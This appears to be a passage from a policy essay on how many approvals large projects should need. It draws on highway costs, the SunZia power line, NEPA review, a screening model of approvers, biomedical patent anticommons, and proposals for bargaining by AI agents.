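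The increase does not seem to have come from states building the easy miles first. Brooks and Liscow measured the slope, the water and wetlands, and the population density along each stretch. Together with fixed differences between states, these explained none of the increase. The historical record even suggests that states often began with the harder stretches, where traffic was worst.

Real construction wages and materials prices rose little. Land and preliminary engineering took less than 18% of spending in most years, and their share fell over time. The states seem to have spent more because they built more into each mile of highway. Compared with miles built before 1970, later ones ran on elevated structures 28% more often and curved 17% more. Noise walls, which hardly existed before the 1970s, became common.

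To test explanations for the extra spending, Brooks and Liscow split the increase into two parts. Let X be something that might drive costs, such as income, and b the extra cost that goes with one more unit of it. Write 0 for the years before 1970 and 1 for the years after. Then

change in cost = b₀(X₁ − X₀) + X₁(b₁ − b₀).

The first term is how much cost would have risen if X had changed but its link to cost had stayed as it was before 1970. Brooks and Liscow count that part of the increase as explained. The increase they were trying to explain, after adjusting for geography, was $5.9 million a mile.

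| Possible driver | Share of the increase explained |
|---|---|
| Wages of construction workers | 0.3% |
| Family income | 31% |
| Home values | 51% |
| Income and home values together | 53% |
| Court cases that mention land use, per person | 38% |
| Income, home values and court cases together | 65% |
| Number of governments per person | No significant share |

The link between an area's wealth and the cost of its highways grew stronger after 1970. Income and home values could affect costs simply because richer people may want quieter and better-looking roads and be willing to pay for them, but Brooks and Liscow attribute the change after 1970 to the rise of what they call "citizen voice". By their count, Congress passed at least eleven significant laws between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s that required officials to consider citizens' concerns, including NEPA. In 1971 the Supreme Court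 made it easier to challenge agencies' decisions, and environmental groups and homeowners organized to use the new rights.

Interstate 696 near Detroit is an example of how this raised costs. Michigan built one leg in the 1960s with little resistance. The second leg, which opened in the 1980s, would have split a largely Jewish community, and residents fought it for decades with lawsuits and the new statutes. The state eventually hired a rabbi as a consultant, sank the whole leg below ground level and built three 700-foot plazas over it, along with noise walls and footpaths. The second leg cost three times as much as the first.

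Lawyers and environmental reports made up little of the cost of an interstate, so Brooks and Liscow think the money went mainly to concessions like these. The state in effect bought consent, as drivers do in the parking-lot model, but it did so by building things the neighbors valued.

The evidence for citizen voice is weaker than the evidence that costs tripled. The court-case measure counts every case that mentions land use, including those unrelated to highways, and many other things changed around 1970. Adding the cases to income and home values raises the explained share only from 53% to 65%, so most of their apparent effect overlaps with that of wealth. The size of the effect is also unclear, because the 2021 version gives it as 38% where it reports the test but as about a quarter in the introduction. The decomposition also relies on income's link to cost before 1970, but a separate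 regression finds no significant link in those years. The published version, Brooks and Liscow (2023), describes the evidence for citizen voice as suggestive.

The last line of the table fits poorly with Fukuyama's argument. If the number of bodies with a say raises costs, one might expect the number of governments per person to explain some of the increase, but it didn't. The measure is crude, since a school district and a water board each count as a government and neither may have any say over a highway, but Brooks and Liscow had no count of the approvals that each mile needed. Their results better fit the claim that citizens gained power to demand expensive changes than the claim that the number of approvals itself raised costs.

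They also decline to call the extra spending waste. A government that once bulldozed neighborhoods without counting the harm should spend more when it has to count it, but the same rights may also have let well-connected homeowners get comforts paid for with federal money. Mehrotra, Turner and Uribe, in *Does the US have an infrastructure cost problem?*, found that the price of new interstate lanes more than doubled between 1984 and 2008, while spending per vehicle-mile traveled on the system fell by 10%.

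### SunZia, from 2006 to 2026

SunZia is a 550-mile power line that carries electricity from a wind farm in New Mexico to Arizona and California. The wind farm has 916 turbines and is more than three times larger than any other in the country. The developer proposed the line in 2006, and the wind farm began commercial operations in June 2026, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Largest wind farm in the United States starts commercial operations* (2026). Construction took less than three of those twenty years.

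The SunZia transmission line needed permission to cross land belonging to several federal agencies, two states and many private owners, as well as certificates from regulators in both states. Interstate gas pipelines don't need such certificates from states, according to Bloomberg Law's *SunZia Project Shows Bottleneck Risk in US Clean Energy Shift*. The main decisions appear in the Bureau of Land Management's *Record of Decision* (2023), a timeline from Senator Martin Heinrich's office (*U.S. Senator Martin Heinrich's Work to Deliver on the Promise*) and a page by a local group, the Cascabel Working Group (*SunZia Status*).

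| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| May 2011 | Defense Department | Accepted the route, if part of it moved north |
| May 2012 | Defense Department | Withdrew its support, citing missile tests |
| June 2013 | Bureau of Land Management | Published the final EIS |
| May 2014 | Defense Department and the Bureau | Agreed on a compromise, with five miles of the line underground |
| January 2015 | Bureau of Land Management | Approved the route |
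| February 2016 | Arizona Corporation Commission | Issued its certificate |
| September 2016 | Bureau of Land Management | Granted a right-of-way over its land |
| September 2018 | New Mexico Public Regulation Commission | Dismissed the application for lack of detail about the route |
| March 2020 | The developer | Applied to change the route |
| February 2023 | Bureau of Land Management | Published a second final EIS |
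| May 2023 | Interior Department | Approved the new route |

Heinrich's office dates New Mexico's dismissal to 2017, but the newspaper report it links to is from September 2018. After the May 2023 approval, the Bureau still had to issue the amended right-of-way. It did so on June 15, after missing its targets, according to the Federal Permitting Dashboard, a government website that tracks large projects. Workers broke ground that September.

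None of these bodies refused SunZia for good. The New Mexico commission dismissed the application but let the developer file again with more detail, much as Bowen would expect. The military is a better example of agreements that don't last. It accepted the route, turned against it when officials at the White Sands Missile Range objected, and accepted it again once the developer agreed to bury five miles of cable. From late 2017 it was again discussing moving that part of the line. John Podesta, a Democratic adviser who saw SunZia on a list of unfinished projects years later, told Heatmap he had thought "we solved that in 2014."

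The second federal review involved 21 cooperating agencies, among them seven counties, the city of Belen and a soil conservation district. Most of them could comment on the plan but not block it, so the figure overstates the number of vetoes. However, the Bureau would not let construction start until the developer had every other permission needed to use land outside the Bureau's control, a condition that works just like an anticommons.

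People who withheld consent were not responsible for the whole delay. The developer asked for the second review, partly to move the line away from the missile range, but also to solve engineering problems, avoid the cost of burying cable and get around difficulties with private land. The new route was also better in some respects. It follows existing power lines through a wildlife refuge, which the Bureau had ruled out in 2013, and it disturbs less new land. The developer studied the movements of sandhill cranes, placed the line where it would disturb them least, and gave the refuge an old farm with water rights. Local conservation groups supported the change.

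Some of the people involved blame too little consultation at the start rather than too much. In *SunZia saga offers transmission lessons* (Axios, 2025), Stephanie Garcia Richard, who manages New Mexico's public lands, says developers should meet affected communities early and use more state land. *Largest US renewable project begins generating electricity* (Storrow, 2026) reports that Native American tribes were still suing in April 2026, arguing that regulators had failed to consult them properly about cultural sites. Garcia Richard's advice resembles the German practice that Fukuyama admires, in which the public has its say before officials settle the plan and has little power to reopen it later.

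The delay also harmed the environment, which the project's reviews were supposed to protect. Herschander (2026), in *How the biggest renewable energy project in US history finally got built*, reports that SunZia will have prevented about 9 million metric tons of carbon dioxide emissions by the summer of 2027, roughly its first year of full operation. An earlier SunZia might have had smaller turbines and fewer customers, so multiplying that figure by the years lost could overstate the total, but each year of delay probably still added millions of tons of emissions.

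SunZia is famous because it was so slow, which makes it a poor guide to how long a typical power line takes. The project survived, but David Getts, who ran the company that first proposed it, told a room of energy lawyers in 2022, after sixteen years on the project, that his company would never do it again. *Renewable-Rich States Push Feds to End Electricity Grid Logjam* (Moore, 2022) reports that he also called it "kind of crazy" to put so much money at risk in one project. If other developers have reached the same conclusion, accumulated approvals have also kept some power lines from being proposed.

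## The case for requiring several approvals

Many of the requirements that slow American builders date from the late 1960s and early 1970s. Congress wrote several of them because highway departments were demolishing city neighborhoods, and residents could do little to stop them.

### Highways through neighborhoods

State highway departments chose the routes of the interstates, and the federal Bureau of Public Roads, which oversaw the departments, usually sided with them. Mohl (2008), in *The Interstates and the Cities*, reports that a single interchange in Miami took up forty blocks, including the black business district and the homes of about 10,000 people, that expressways displaced some 19,000 people in Cleveland, and that three and a half miles of road in Pittsburgh forced out 5,800. Nationwide, more than a million people lost their homes in the first two decades of construction, according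 to the Los Angeles Times' *The racist history of America's interstate highway boom* (2021). In Nashville, officials put a curve in Interstate 40 to spare a white community, and the black residents in its new path sued and lost.

Few residents of the leveled districts owned cars, so the people who lost their homes often did not use the road. A state paid only 10% of the construction cost, and until July 1965 federal law did not require it to help displaced families find other housing. A highway department in this position is like a herder who adds a goat to a shared pasture, because other people bear most of the damage.

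A majority can approve a project that costs others more than the majority gains. Suppose a freeway is worth $500 to each of 100,000 drivers and costs each of 2,000 families $30,000 more than the state pays them. The drivers gain $50 million and the families lose $60 million, but the drivers would win a vote by fifty to one. If the road needs the families' consent as a group, the state has to move it, compensate them properly or give it up. But if each family has its own veto, the state faces 2,000 possible holdouts and might fail to build even a road worth ten times as much.

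Congress mostly chose something milder than either kind of veto. A 1966 law kept federally funded highways out of parks and historic sites unless officials had considered all possible alternatives. In 1968 the Federal Highway Administration began requiring two public hearings, one on a highway's corridor and one on its design. That year Congress also made states provide decent replacement housing before they acquired property for a route. NEPA, which President Nixon signed on January 1, 1970, covered federal actions of every kind. The Environmental Law Institute's *NEPA Success Stories* (2010) credits much of the law's design to Lynton Caldwell, a professor advising the Senate, who wanted an "action-forcing mechanism" that would make officials describe a project's harms and the alternatives to it in public before they decided.

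The protests and the new rules stopped some very destructive plans. Washington, D.C., never built a planned inner loop that would have demolished 65,000 housing units. But Mohl gives much of the credit for such victories to new officials in the Department of Transportation, which took over the Bureau of Public Roads in 1967. Its first secretary, Alan Boyd, told audiences that the freeway revolts were a good thing, and in January 1969 he struck a disputed Potomac bridge from the list of approved interstates. States had needed federal approval before Boyd arrived, but it became a more serious check when somebody less devoted to highways was in charge of it.

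### Plans that changed under review

In 1998 the Department of Energy published a draft environmental impact statement (EIS) on its nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. The draft's accident scenarios left out wildfire. A forester from the nearby national forest raised the danger at a public hearing, and the Interior Department raised it in a written comment. The Department of Energy then estimated that a large fire was likely about once in ten years. It committed to cutting firebreaks and thinning the woods, and the laboratory replaced the wooden pallets under its waste drums with aluminum ones. In May 2000, eight months after that commitment, a controlled burn by the National Park Service escaped and burned about 30% of the laboratory's land.

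The Environmental Law Institute, which worked with environmental groups to assemble this case and a dozen others, believes the damage would otherwise have been worse. That seems likely, though nobody can say by how much. The case supports hearing outsiders more than it supports giving them vetoes. Neither the forester nor the Interior Department could veto the laboratory's actions, but the Department of Energy had to respond to their comments.

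Sometimes the delay itself has saved money. In 1989 the Department of Energy began an environmental impact statement on new reactors to make tritium, a radioactive gas used in nuclear weapons that decays and needs replacing. It expected to build reactors at two sites. The Cold War ended before the department finished the study, and by 1992 it was considering the possibility that it would need 75% less tritium. It eventually used existing power reactors instead and saved billions of dollars. "Thank God for NEPA," the energy secretary, James Watkins, told a House committee. Nobody at the department had predicted the Soviet collapse, so this was partly luck. Waiting has some value whenever the need for a project may disappear, but the wait for the SunZia transmission line brought no such benefit.

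Examples chosen by supporters can't show how often environmental review helps. *NEPA—Substantive Effectiveness Under a Procedural Mandate* (Ruple and Capone, 2016) compared oil and gas projects in four western states as first proposed with the versions that agencies approved. The approved versions did substantially less environmental damage. Most of the reduction came between the draft and final environmental impact statements, and it was larger when the statement considered more alternatives. Other environmental laws may explain some of the improvement, though Ruple and Capone doubt they explain all of it. A company that expects to make concessions may also propose more than it wants, which would make the reductions look larger than they were.

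A second study, *NEPA, FLPMA, and Impact Reduction* (Ruple and Capone, 2017), covers sixteen environmental impact statements for federal land plans. The revised plans protected significantly more land surface from damage, with no statistically significant change in jobs or the pace of drilling. However, sixteen plans are too few to rule out a moderate economic loss.

Comparisons of this kind leave out projects that agencies changed before any EIS began. The law professor Eric Biber discusses these projects in Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* (2025). An agency can avoid a full EIS by making a project less harmful, so it has a reason to make changes early. An agency full of dam engineers must also hire fisheries scientists if it has to study the effects on fish, and those scientists probably care about fish and will speak up for them in meetings. The incentive to avoid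 an EIS can also backfire, because an agency may skip useful work, such as clearing brush from a forest that is likely to burn.

### Approvals as a screen

People also make mistakes, and a second person may catch what the first one missed. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz built a theory of organizations on this idea. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) compares organizations that centralize their decisions with ones that don't. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) allows for any number of successive approvers, all of whom must agree.

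Their approvers all want the same thing but sometimes misjudge a project, whereas the permit holders in the parking-lot model make no mistakes but each wants more money. A real approver can both misjudge a project and want more money.

Let a be the share of proposed actions that are good. A good action is worth 1 and a harmful one costs H. Each approver passes a good action with probability p₁ and a harmful one with the smaller probability p₂, and judges independently of the others. With n approvers, the chances that everyone agrees are p₁ⁿ and p₂ⁿ, so the expected value per proposed action is

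V(n) = a·p₁ⁿ − (1 − a)·H·p₂ⁿ.

Suppose that 1% of proposed actions are harmful, and that each approver independently passes 95% of good actions and 20% of harmful ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, 9,900 are good and 100 are harmful. One approver passes 9,405 good ones and 20 harmful ones. A second stops 16 of those 20 but also blocks 470 good ones. If each good action brings a benefit of 1 and each harmful action does 100 in damage, the second approver prevents 1,600 in damage and loses 470 in benefits. A third prevents about 320 in damage but loses about 447 in benefits, so adding a third makes things worse.

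The table gives the expected value per proposed action for different costs of harm.

| Cost of a harmful action | No approver | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | **0.92** | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 100 | −0.01 | 0.74 | **0.85** | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | −9.01 | −1.06 | 0.49 | 0.77 | **0.79** | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | −99.01 | −19.06 | −3.11 | 0.05 | 0.65 | **0.73** | 0.72 |

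When harm is very severe, having too few approvers is much worse than having too many. In the bottom row, adding a sixth approver loses about 0.01 per action, while having only two approvers turns a profitable activity into a ruinous one. Someone who doesn't know how bad the harm could be therefore has a good reason to err toward more approvals.

Sah and Stiglitz also derive the best number of approvers. If reviewing costs nothing and n need not be a whole number, it is

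n* = ln[((1 − a)H/a) × (ln p₂/ln p₁)] / ln(p₁/p₂).

This gives 2.2 approvers when the harm, H, is 100 and 5.2 when it is 10,000. The best number rises slowly because it depends on the logarithm of H, so the harm must become 4.75 times as large (0.95 divided by 0.20) to justify one more approver. The 70 clearances in Oakland covered many separate decisions, but if they had all been checks on one action, justifying them would have required the harm from a bad outcome to be more than 10⁴⁷ times the benefit of a good one.

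Reviews take time and money, which lowers the best number of approvers. When the harm is 100, a second approver is not worthwhile if each review costs more than about 12% of the value of a good action. Sah and Stiglitz also note that, of the arrangements they compare, a chain of approvals causes the most delay.

An organization can have many approvers without giving each of them a veto. If three people review an action and any two can approve it, 99% of good actions and about 10% of harmful ones get through. When the loss from a harmful action is 100, this rule yields 0.88 per action, compared with 0.85 for two people who must both agree. When the loss is 10,000, requiring six approvals from seven reviewers yields 0.91, compared with 0.73 for five reviewers who must all agree. The larger panel requires more reviewing, so it may not be worthwhile for small decisions. But the model supports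 getting several opinions much more than it supports letting any one person refuse.

### When approvers make the same mistakes

All of these numbers assume that the approvers judge independently. Suppose instead that they all read the same file, and that one harmful action in ten looks harmless in it. Each approver still passes 20% of harmful actions overall, so testing any one of them would not reveal the difference. But at least 10% of harmful actions get through, however many approvers there are. If a harmful action causes a loss of 100, the second approver adds 0.04 per action instead of 0.11. If it causes a loss of 10,000, the result with five approvers is a loss of more than 9 per action instead of a gain of 0.73, and adding a hundred more approvers would not prevent the loss.

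Approvers can also fail by relying on one another. The planned route of Interstate 40 through Overton Park in Memphis would have destroyed 26 of the park's 342 acres. The Bureau of Public Roads approved the route in 1956, and the federal highway administrator did so in 1966, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Section 4(f) Tutorial*. The city council supported it, and even Boyd agreed in 1968. His successor, John Volpe, gave the final approval in 1969. By then the statute, as quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Overton Park* opinion, allowed a highway through a park only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative.

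Residents sued, arguing that the secretary had merely relied on the city council. The Supreme Court ruled for them in 1971 and sent the case back. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1972), the trial judge then found that Volpe, contrary to his testimony, had not considered other routes before he approved this one. It took the lawsuit to reveal this, although the route had passed five officials and bodies by 1969, the last of them Volpe. Interstate 40 was never built through the park.

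Something similar may still happen with highways. Streetsblog's *Do Environmental Reviews for Road Projects Help the Environment?* (2015) reports that the Federal Highway Administration very rarely stops a state's project over faulty traffic projections. An approver that sees its job as helping the applicant will approve nearly everything, so requiring its approval adds delay but little protection. Requiring several people to approve an AI agent's actions would add little protection for much the same reason if they all relied on the agent's own summary.

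An outsider is sometimes more useful than another agency. The Army Corps of Engineers and several state agencies spent years on a 1,500-page draft environmental impact statement about putting non-native oysters in the Chesapeake Bay. In 2009 a retired test pilot checked its tables and models and found mathematical errors that understated the risk of some options by several orders of magnitude, according to the Environmental Law Institute. The Corps corrected the study, and officials decided that the risk was too great. The agencies had been working from the same figures, so another agency might not have found the errors.

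Repeated applications also weaken the screen. Bowen's correction to the Oakland arithmetic allowed an applicant three tries at each clearance, which helps bad projects as well as good ones. If each decision is independent, an approver who passes 20% of harmful actions at the first request will pass 49% of them within three. Two such approvers will let through 24% of harmful actions, instead of 4%. This matters less if applicants fix the problem before they reapply, as the developer of SunZia did when it moved its line away from the missile range.

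### Whether the benefits have been measured

Critics of review answer that its defenders have some good anecdotes but few measurements. In *Getting Infrastructure Built* (2025), Zachary Liscow, who co-wrote the study of interstate costs, surveys the evidence and concludes that American permitting is slow, infrastructure is expensive, and environmental outcomes are "not particularly good". The delays would be easier to defend if the United States were getting an unusually clean environment in return. But these findings don't establish what review contributes, because outcomes might be worse without it.

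In a brief for the Pacific Legal Foundation, a law firm that campaigns for property rights, Gilliard and Jenkins (2025) go further and favor repealing NEPA. They think a separate duty to study environmental harms is redundant because Congress later passed the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act, which limit pollution and protect species directly. This is a reasonable objection to a review that only repeats what another permit requires. It applies less well to Los Alamos, where the overlooked danger was a forest fire.

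Biber defends NEPA in Legal Planet's *What are the benefits of NEPA?* (2025) as a backstop for harms that no other statute covers, including new ones and ones that build up across many projects. He also thinks vetoes can keep policy from swinging too far when a new administration takes over, which makes it safer to invest in areas like clean energy. But he concedes that the benefits are hard to measure, while the paperwork and stopped projects are easy to see. He doubts that the people who take part in reviews are a fair sample of the public, and he would seriously consider changing how NEPA applies to projects that help the environment on balance.

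In the screening model, the right number of approvals depends on the missing measurements. If one action in a thousand is harmful instead of one in a hundred, and each harmful action causes a loss of 100, a single approver does better than two. Choosing the right number for power lines would require knowing how many proposed lines are harmful, how harmful they are, and how often each reviewer notices. The studies by Ruple and Capone measure how much plans change, not these quantities.

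Defenders could fairly reply that critics have a measurement problem too. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Permitting Reform and the Incidence of NEPA as a Source of "Delays"* argues that most delay has causes other than review, such as inadequate budgets and poor coordination between agencies. The people who save time when a review is cut also may not be the ones who suffer if something goes wrong. *The Price of Speed* (Xuereb 2026) argues that weakening NEPA redistributes risk. *Legal Scholars Raise New Alarms About BAAJA* (Camacho 2026), written while the House was considering the bill, called some of its provisions harmful, including those on data centers and community input.

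In *Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure*, Liscow (2025) argues that a "green bargain" could make projects faster and cheaper while giving the broader public more influence and narrow interests less. That would address part of what went wrong with the highways, where the families in the way had almost no influence. It would not settle how much weight to give 2,000 families who would lose their homes to a road that 100,000 drivers want.

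## Whether veto holders bargain their way out

The two permit holders in the parking-lot model each earn less by setting their fees separately than they would by agreeing on a lower total, so one would expect them to negotiate. The economist Ronald Coase argued more generally that if bargaining takes no time, effort or money, people with conflicting interests will reach a deal that leaves them all better off, whoever has the legal right at the start.

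Suppose a bakery earns an extra $900 a month by running its ovens at night, and the noise bothers a neighbor, who would put up with it for $400. If the neighbor has a right to quiet, the bakery can pay somewhere between $400 and $900 and keep baking. If the bakery has a right to make noise, the neighbor would have to offer more than $900 to stop it, and quiet isn't worth that much to them. The ovens run either way, and the law determines only whether the bakery has to pay the neighbor.

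Coase knew that bargaining usually involves transaction costs, which are the costs of finding the people affected, negotiating with them and enforcing the result. Seb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, describes Coase's argument as a benchmark for a world without these costs. In the anticommons model, veto holders decide separately, but Coase's argument implies that they will decide together if transaction costs are low enough. Biomedical patents are the best-studied test of which happens.

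### The prediction about drug research

A patent lets its owner forbid others to use an invention for a limited time. From 1980 onward, US courts and Congress allowed patents on life-forms, gene fragments and many laboratory techniques, and encouraged universities to patent discoveries made with federal money. Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg warned in *Science* in 1998 that a company developing a drug might need consent from many owners of research tools, such as genes, laboratory mice and methods of copying DNA. They expected some negotiations to fail. In other cases, the royalties might add up to more than the drug was worth, a problem known as royalty stacking.

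Walsh, Arora and Cohen (2003), in *Effects of Research Tool Patents and Licensing on Biomedical Innovation*, give reasons to expect licensing to be difficult. Every license costs something to negotiate, so the total cost grows with the number of owners. Universities, start-ups and chemical companies have different goals and habits. Nobody knows what an early discovery is worth, so a buyer and a seller can honestly disagree about its price. The chance that every negotiation succeeds also falls as the number of negotiations grows, as with the clearances in Oakland.

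Negotiations over patents had broken down before. The Marconi Company, the inventor Lee De Forest and his main licensee, AT&T, disagreed over radio patents for about ten years, until the US Navy urged the creation of RCA in 1919. The Wright brothers refused to license their airplane patent, and other companies then patented improvements of their own. The manufacturers agreed to license one another automatically only after the First World War began and the Secretary of the Navy intervened. However, semiconductor makers routinely trade licenses, even though they also face many patents with different owners.

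### What researchers and companies reported

Walsh and colleagues interviewed 70 people, including lawyers, managers and scientists from 10 pharmaceutical firms, 15 biotechnology firms and 6 universities. Of the 55 who discussed the issue, 54 could not name a project that had stopped because several patent owners failed to agree. The interviewers heard of one project that royalty stacking had killed, and the people involved blamed a manager who had promised away shares of the revenue without checking earlier promises. One lawyer said there were other such cases but client privilege prevented sharing details.

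A project needs far fewer licenses than there are patents related to it. Heller and Eisenberg pointed to more than 100 patents mentioning one family of cell receptors. Two critics reviewed 135 such patents and concluded that a company screening drugs against the receptor would need at most a few licenses. About ten people from industry told Walsh and colleagues that a complicated project might involve 6 to 12 patents they had to deal with seriously, but that the usual number was zero. Total royalties for research tools were normally 1% to 5% of a drug's sales.

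The best-known success is Golden Rice, which genetic engineers altered to contain beta-carotene. It involved as many as 70 pieces of intellectual property and 15 of technical property, belonging to 31 institutions. After about a year of negotiation, Monsanto, Zeneca and others agreed to license their rights for free in poor countries. Aid agencies were pressing for a deal, though, and the owners gave up little because there was no clear commercial market. None of the patents applied in some of the countries, including Bangladesh and Thailand.

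Academic scientists had even less trouble with patents. Eisenberg (2008), in *Noncompliance, Nonenforcement, Nonproblem?*, reviews the evidence on her own prediction, including Walsh, Cho and Cohen's (2005) survey of 414 biomedical researchers in universities, government and nonprofit laboratories. Only 5% regularly checked whether a patent covered their work, and 8% believed they had used someone else's patented knowledge in the previous two years. Of the 32 researchers who knew of a relevant patent, four changed their approach, five lost more than a month and none abandoned the work. When Walsh, Cho and Cohen asked respondents why they had decided against a project, 3% rated too many patents as a highly important reason.

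Other surveys found more difficulty. In a survey of American scientists in many fields, 25% of academics and 40% of those in industry had had trouble acquiring protected technology. Of those who had trouble, 38% said licensing negotiations had broken down, or about one in eight of all respondents. German companies told interviewers they could tolerate one to three licenses per product but increasingly needed seven or more. In an Australian survey, 18% of the firms that replied had changed their research because a patent blocked a tool or material, although only 27% of the firms approached had replied. Some of these failures must have involved a single stubborn owner, which is an ordinary monopoly problem that would exist without an anticommons.

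Asking people about obstacles also misses the ones they never noticed. Murray and Stern, in *Do formal intellectual property rights hinder the free flow of scientific knowledge?*, used citations instead. Scientists sometimes both publish and patent a discovery, and the patent usually arrives after the paper. Eisenberg reports that they found that the patent, once issued, reduced later citations to the paper. This suggests that patents discourage some follow-up research even if few scientists can name a project they gave up. The finding is weak evidence about bargaining among several owners, since one patent could have the same effect.

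Interviews about stopped projects can also miss those that companies never started because they foresaw patent problems. A biotechnology lawyer told Walsh and colleagues that when the patent situation looks too formidable, "the project never gets off the ground". They reply that if this were common, some companies would misjudge the risk and get stuck halfway, and almost none did. This argument is reasonable for tools whose importance emerges only during the work, since companies can't avoid patents they don't yet know they need. It is weaker for patents that a lawyer can find by searching before the project begins, as this lawyer's firm was doing.

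### Why so many patents block nobody

Much of the encouraging evidence comes from people who never bargained. A third of the industry respondents in the 2003 interviews admitted to sometimes using patented tools without a license, as did all nine respondents from university and government laboratories. Most research yields no product, so companies saw little point in paying for a tool before they had something to sell. Many academics believed that the law exempted research, though a federal appeals court confirmed in 2002 that the exemption is very narrow.

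Eisenberg attributes the pattern to which side has to act first. A patent owner must find the person using the invention and then threaten or sue them, which is rarely worth the trouble when that person is a professor with no profits. High transaction costs therefore protect the user. For physical materials, such as cell lines and mice, those costs block the user instead, because a scientist who wants the materials has to ask for them. If the owner is busy or the two universities' lawyers disagree over a form, nothing arrives. In the 2005 survey, 19% of the researchers who had asked for a material reported that their latest request had failed. Cohen and Walsh likewise conclude that secrecy and colleagues who keep their materials shut academics out more often than patents do.

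Like the scientist who needs the mice, a builder who needs a permit can't start work and wait to see whether anyone objects, so any delay at the permit office delays the project. The low number of research projects blocked by patents is therefore a poor guide to how many bridges would get built if they needed as many permits. Those research projects are better compared with construction under a rule that lets work begin unless an official objects by a deadline.

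Patent owners are also less aggressive when they expect to deal with the same people again. A university official told Walsh and colleagues that anyone who sued a university would become "an instant pariah", and companies said they depended on academics for ideas and future licenses. Miami Children's Hospital, which had no comparable business to protect, charged $12.50 for each use of its patented test for Canavan disease, when the test reportedly cost $8 or $9 to perform. DuPont became more aggressive about its patent on cancer-prone laboratory mice after it left molecular biology. A landowner on the route of a power line will probably deal with the developer only once, which makes it tempting to hold out.

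Owners enforce their rights when the user is visible and earning money, as hospital laboratories that sell genetic tests are. In one survey, a quarter of laboratory physicians had abandoned a clinical test because of a patent. But one company often controlled the key patent in these cases, so having too few owners to bargain with was more of a problem than having too many.

### Ways out, and which of them exist for a permit

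Patent owners can form a pool and license their patents together, as the airplane manufacturers had to do. This is faster than collecting consents one patent at a time because it turns many vetoes into one. The joint price should also be lower than the sum of the separate prices.

An owner can also publish standard terms that anyone may accept. Stanford and the University of California did this with the basic technique for recombining DNA, which they licensed for about $10,000 a year plus 0.5% to 3% of sales. Several hundred licensees signed up, and the universities earned an estimated $200 million. Standard terms help most when many people need the same tool, because the owner doesn't have to negotiate with each of them separately.

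Where owners will not agree, a government can force a sale. Under compulsory purchase, the state or a company acting with its authority takes land and pays compensation, so the owner can dispute the price but can't refuse. Compulsory licensing similarly makes a patent holder let others use the invention for a fee. Both end the holdout but risk paying too little to an owner who truly valued what they lost.

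An official's permit has an equivalent for some of these, but it usually takes a change in the law to create one.

| Way out | With a patent | With an official's permit |
|---|---|---|
| Pool | Owners license their patents together | One office decides on behalf of several, if the law allows it |
| Standard terms | Anyone may use the invention at a published price | Anyone who meets published conditions may go ahead |
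| Compulsory purchase | The state orders a sale or license and sets the payment | There is nothing to buy, but a legislature can override or abolish the requirement |
| Quiet infringement | Common in laboratories | Illegal, and hard to hide for anything large |
| Avoidance | The user finds another technique | The builder changes the project so that it needs no permit |

The German authority that Fukuyama admires resembles a pool because it rules on a whole application at once. Two American agencies can't combine their authority this way by paying each other, since neither owns its authority and Congress decides who holds it. Avoidance is the only way out that a builder can usually try alone, but it can make the project worse, as when a developer picks a poorer site because it needs fewer approvals.

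The closest a developer can lawfully come to buying consent is a community benefit agreement, a contract with local groups. The developer might promise jobs for residents, cheap apartments or a park, and the groups promise to support the project or at least not to fight it. The groups can give up only their own opposition, so the official still has to decide on the merits. But there will be fewer angry people at the hearing and probably fewer lawsuits afterward.

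Like a settlement with one plaintiff, these agreements bind only the people who sign them, and each one signed shows other groups that they can gain by opposing a project. It can also be unclear whether a group represents the people who will live beside the project or mainly its own members. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether an agreement compensates neighbors for noise and dust, as a bargain should under Coase's argument, or pays whoever could file the most troublesome lawsuit, which is closer to a toll.

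### Bargaining by AI agents

Several writers now expect AI agents to make bargaining much cheaper. Alex Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, writes that AI is already "collapsing" transaction costs. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote his essay in a personal capacity, describes a possible future in which everyone has an agent that knows their preferences and can negotiate for them with millions of others. If a developer wanted to put up an ugly building, the developer's agent would find out how much compensation each nearby homeowner would accept. The building would go ahead only if it was worth more to the developer than the total compensation.

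Krier recognizes that a homeowner might name an absurd price. His first answer is a bargaining club, in which each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept and software combines the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the deal goes through, every owner receives the same price. Krier argues that owners therefore gain nothing by exaggerating and may prevent the deal.

That is harder to achieve than he suggests. Suppose five owners would accept $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000, and a developer stands to gain $200,000. The minimums add up to $150,000, so a deal would leave $50,000 to share. But a common price has to satisfy the most reluctant owner, so the developer would have to pay all five $50,000, or $250,000 in total, and would refuse. If the club instead paid each owner their stated minimum, all five would have a reason to exaggerate, and if each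 added $12,000, the total would reach $210,000 and the deal would fail again. Even if a richer developer could afford a common price, the owner with the highest minimum would set it and could gain by raising it. The problem comes from the owners' private knowledge of what they would accept, so faster computers don't remove it.

Krier's other answers are stronger, but they rely on new rules more than on cheap bargaining. Owners who keep naming very high prices would pay a tax on the value they claim. At a rate of 1%, someone who demanded $10 million would owe $100,000 a year. A group that blocked a project would also have to compensate everyone else for their losses. Such rules would discourage holdouts, and a legislature could enact versions of them without AI. They would also hurt a retired couple with little cash who don't want to move. Krier accepts that wealth affects what people can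 bid, and that society has to choose who starts with which rights. He also leaves some decisions to the state, such as whether anyone may make a dangerous pathogen.

His proposal would mainly replace the planning permit with rights that the neighbors can sell. Where the official's approval is still required, agents could do little more than prepare a better application or find a route with fewer objectors.

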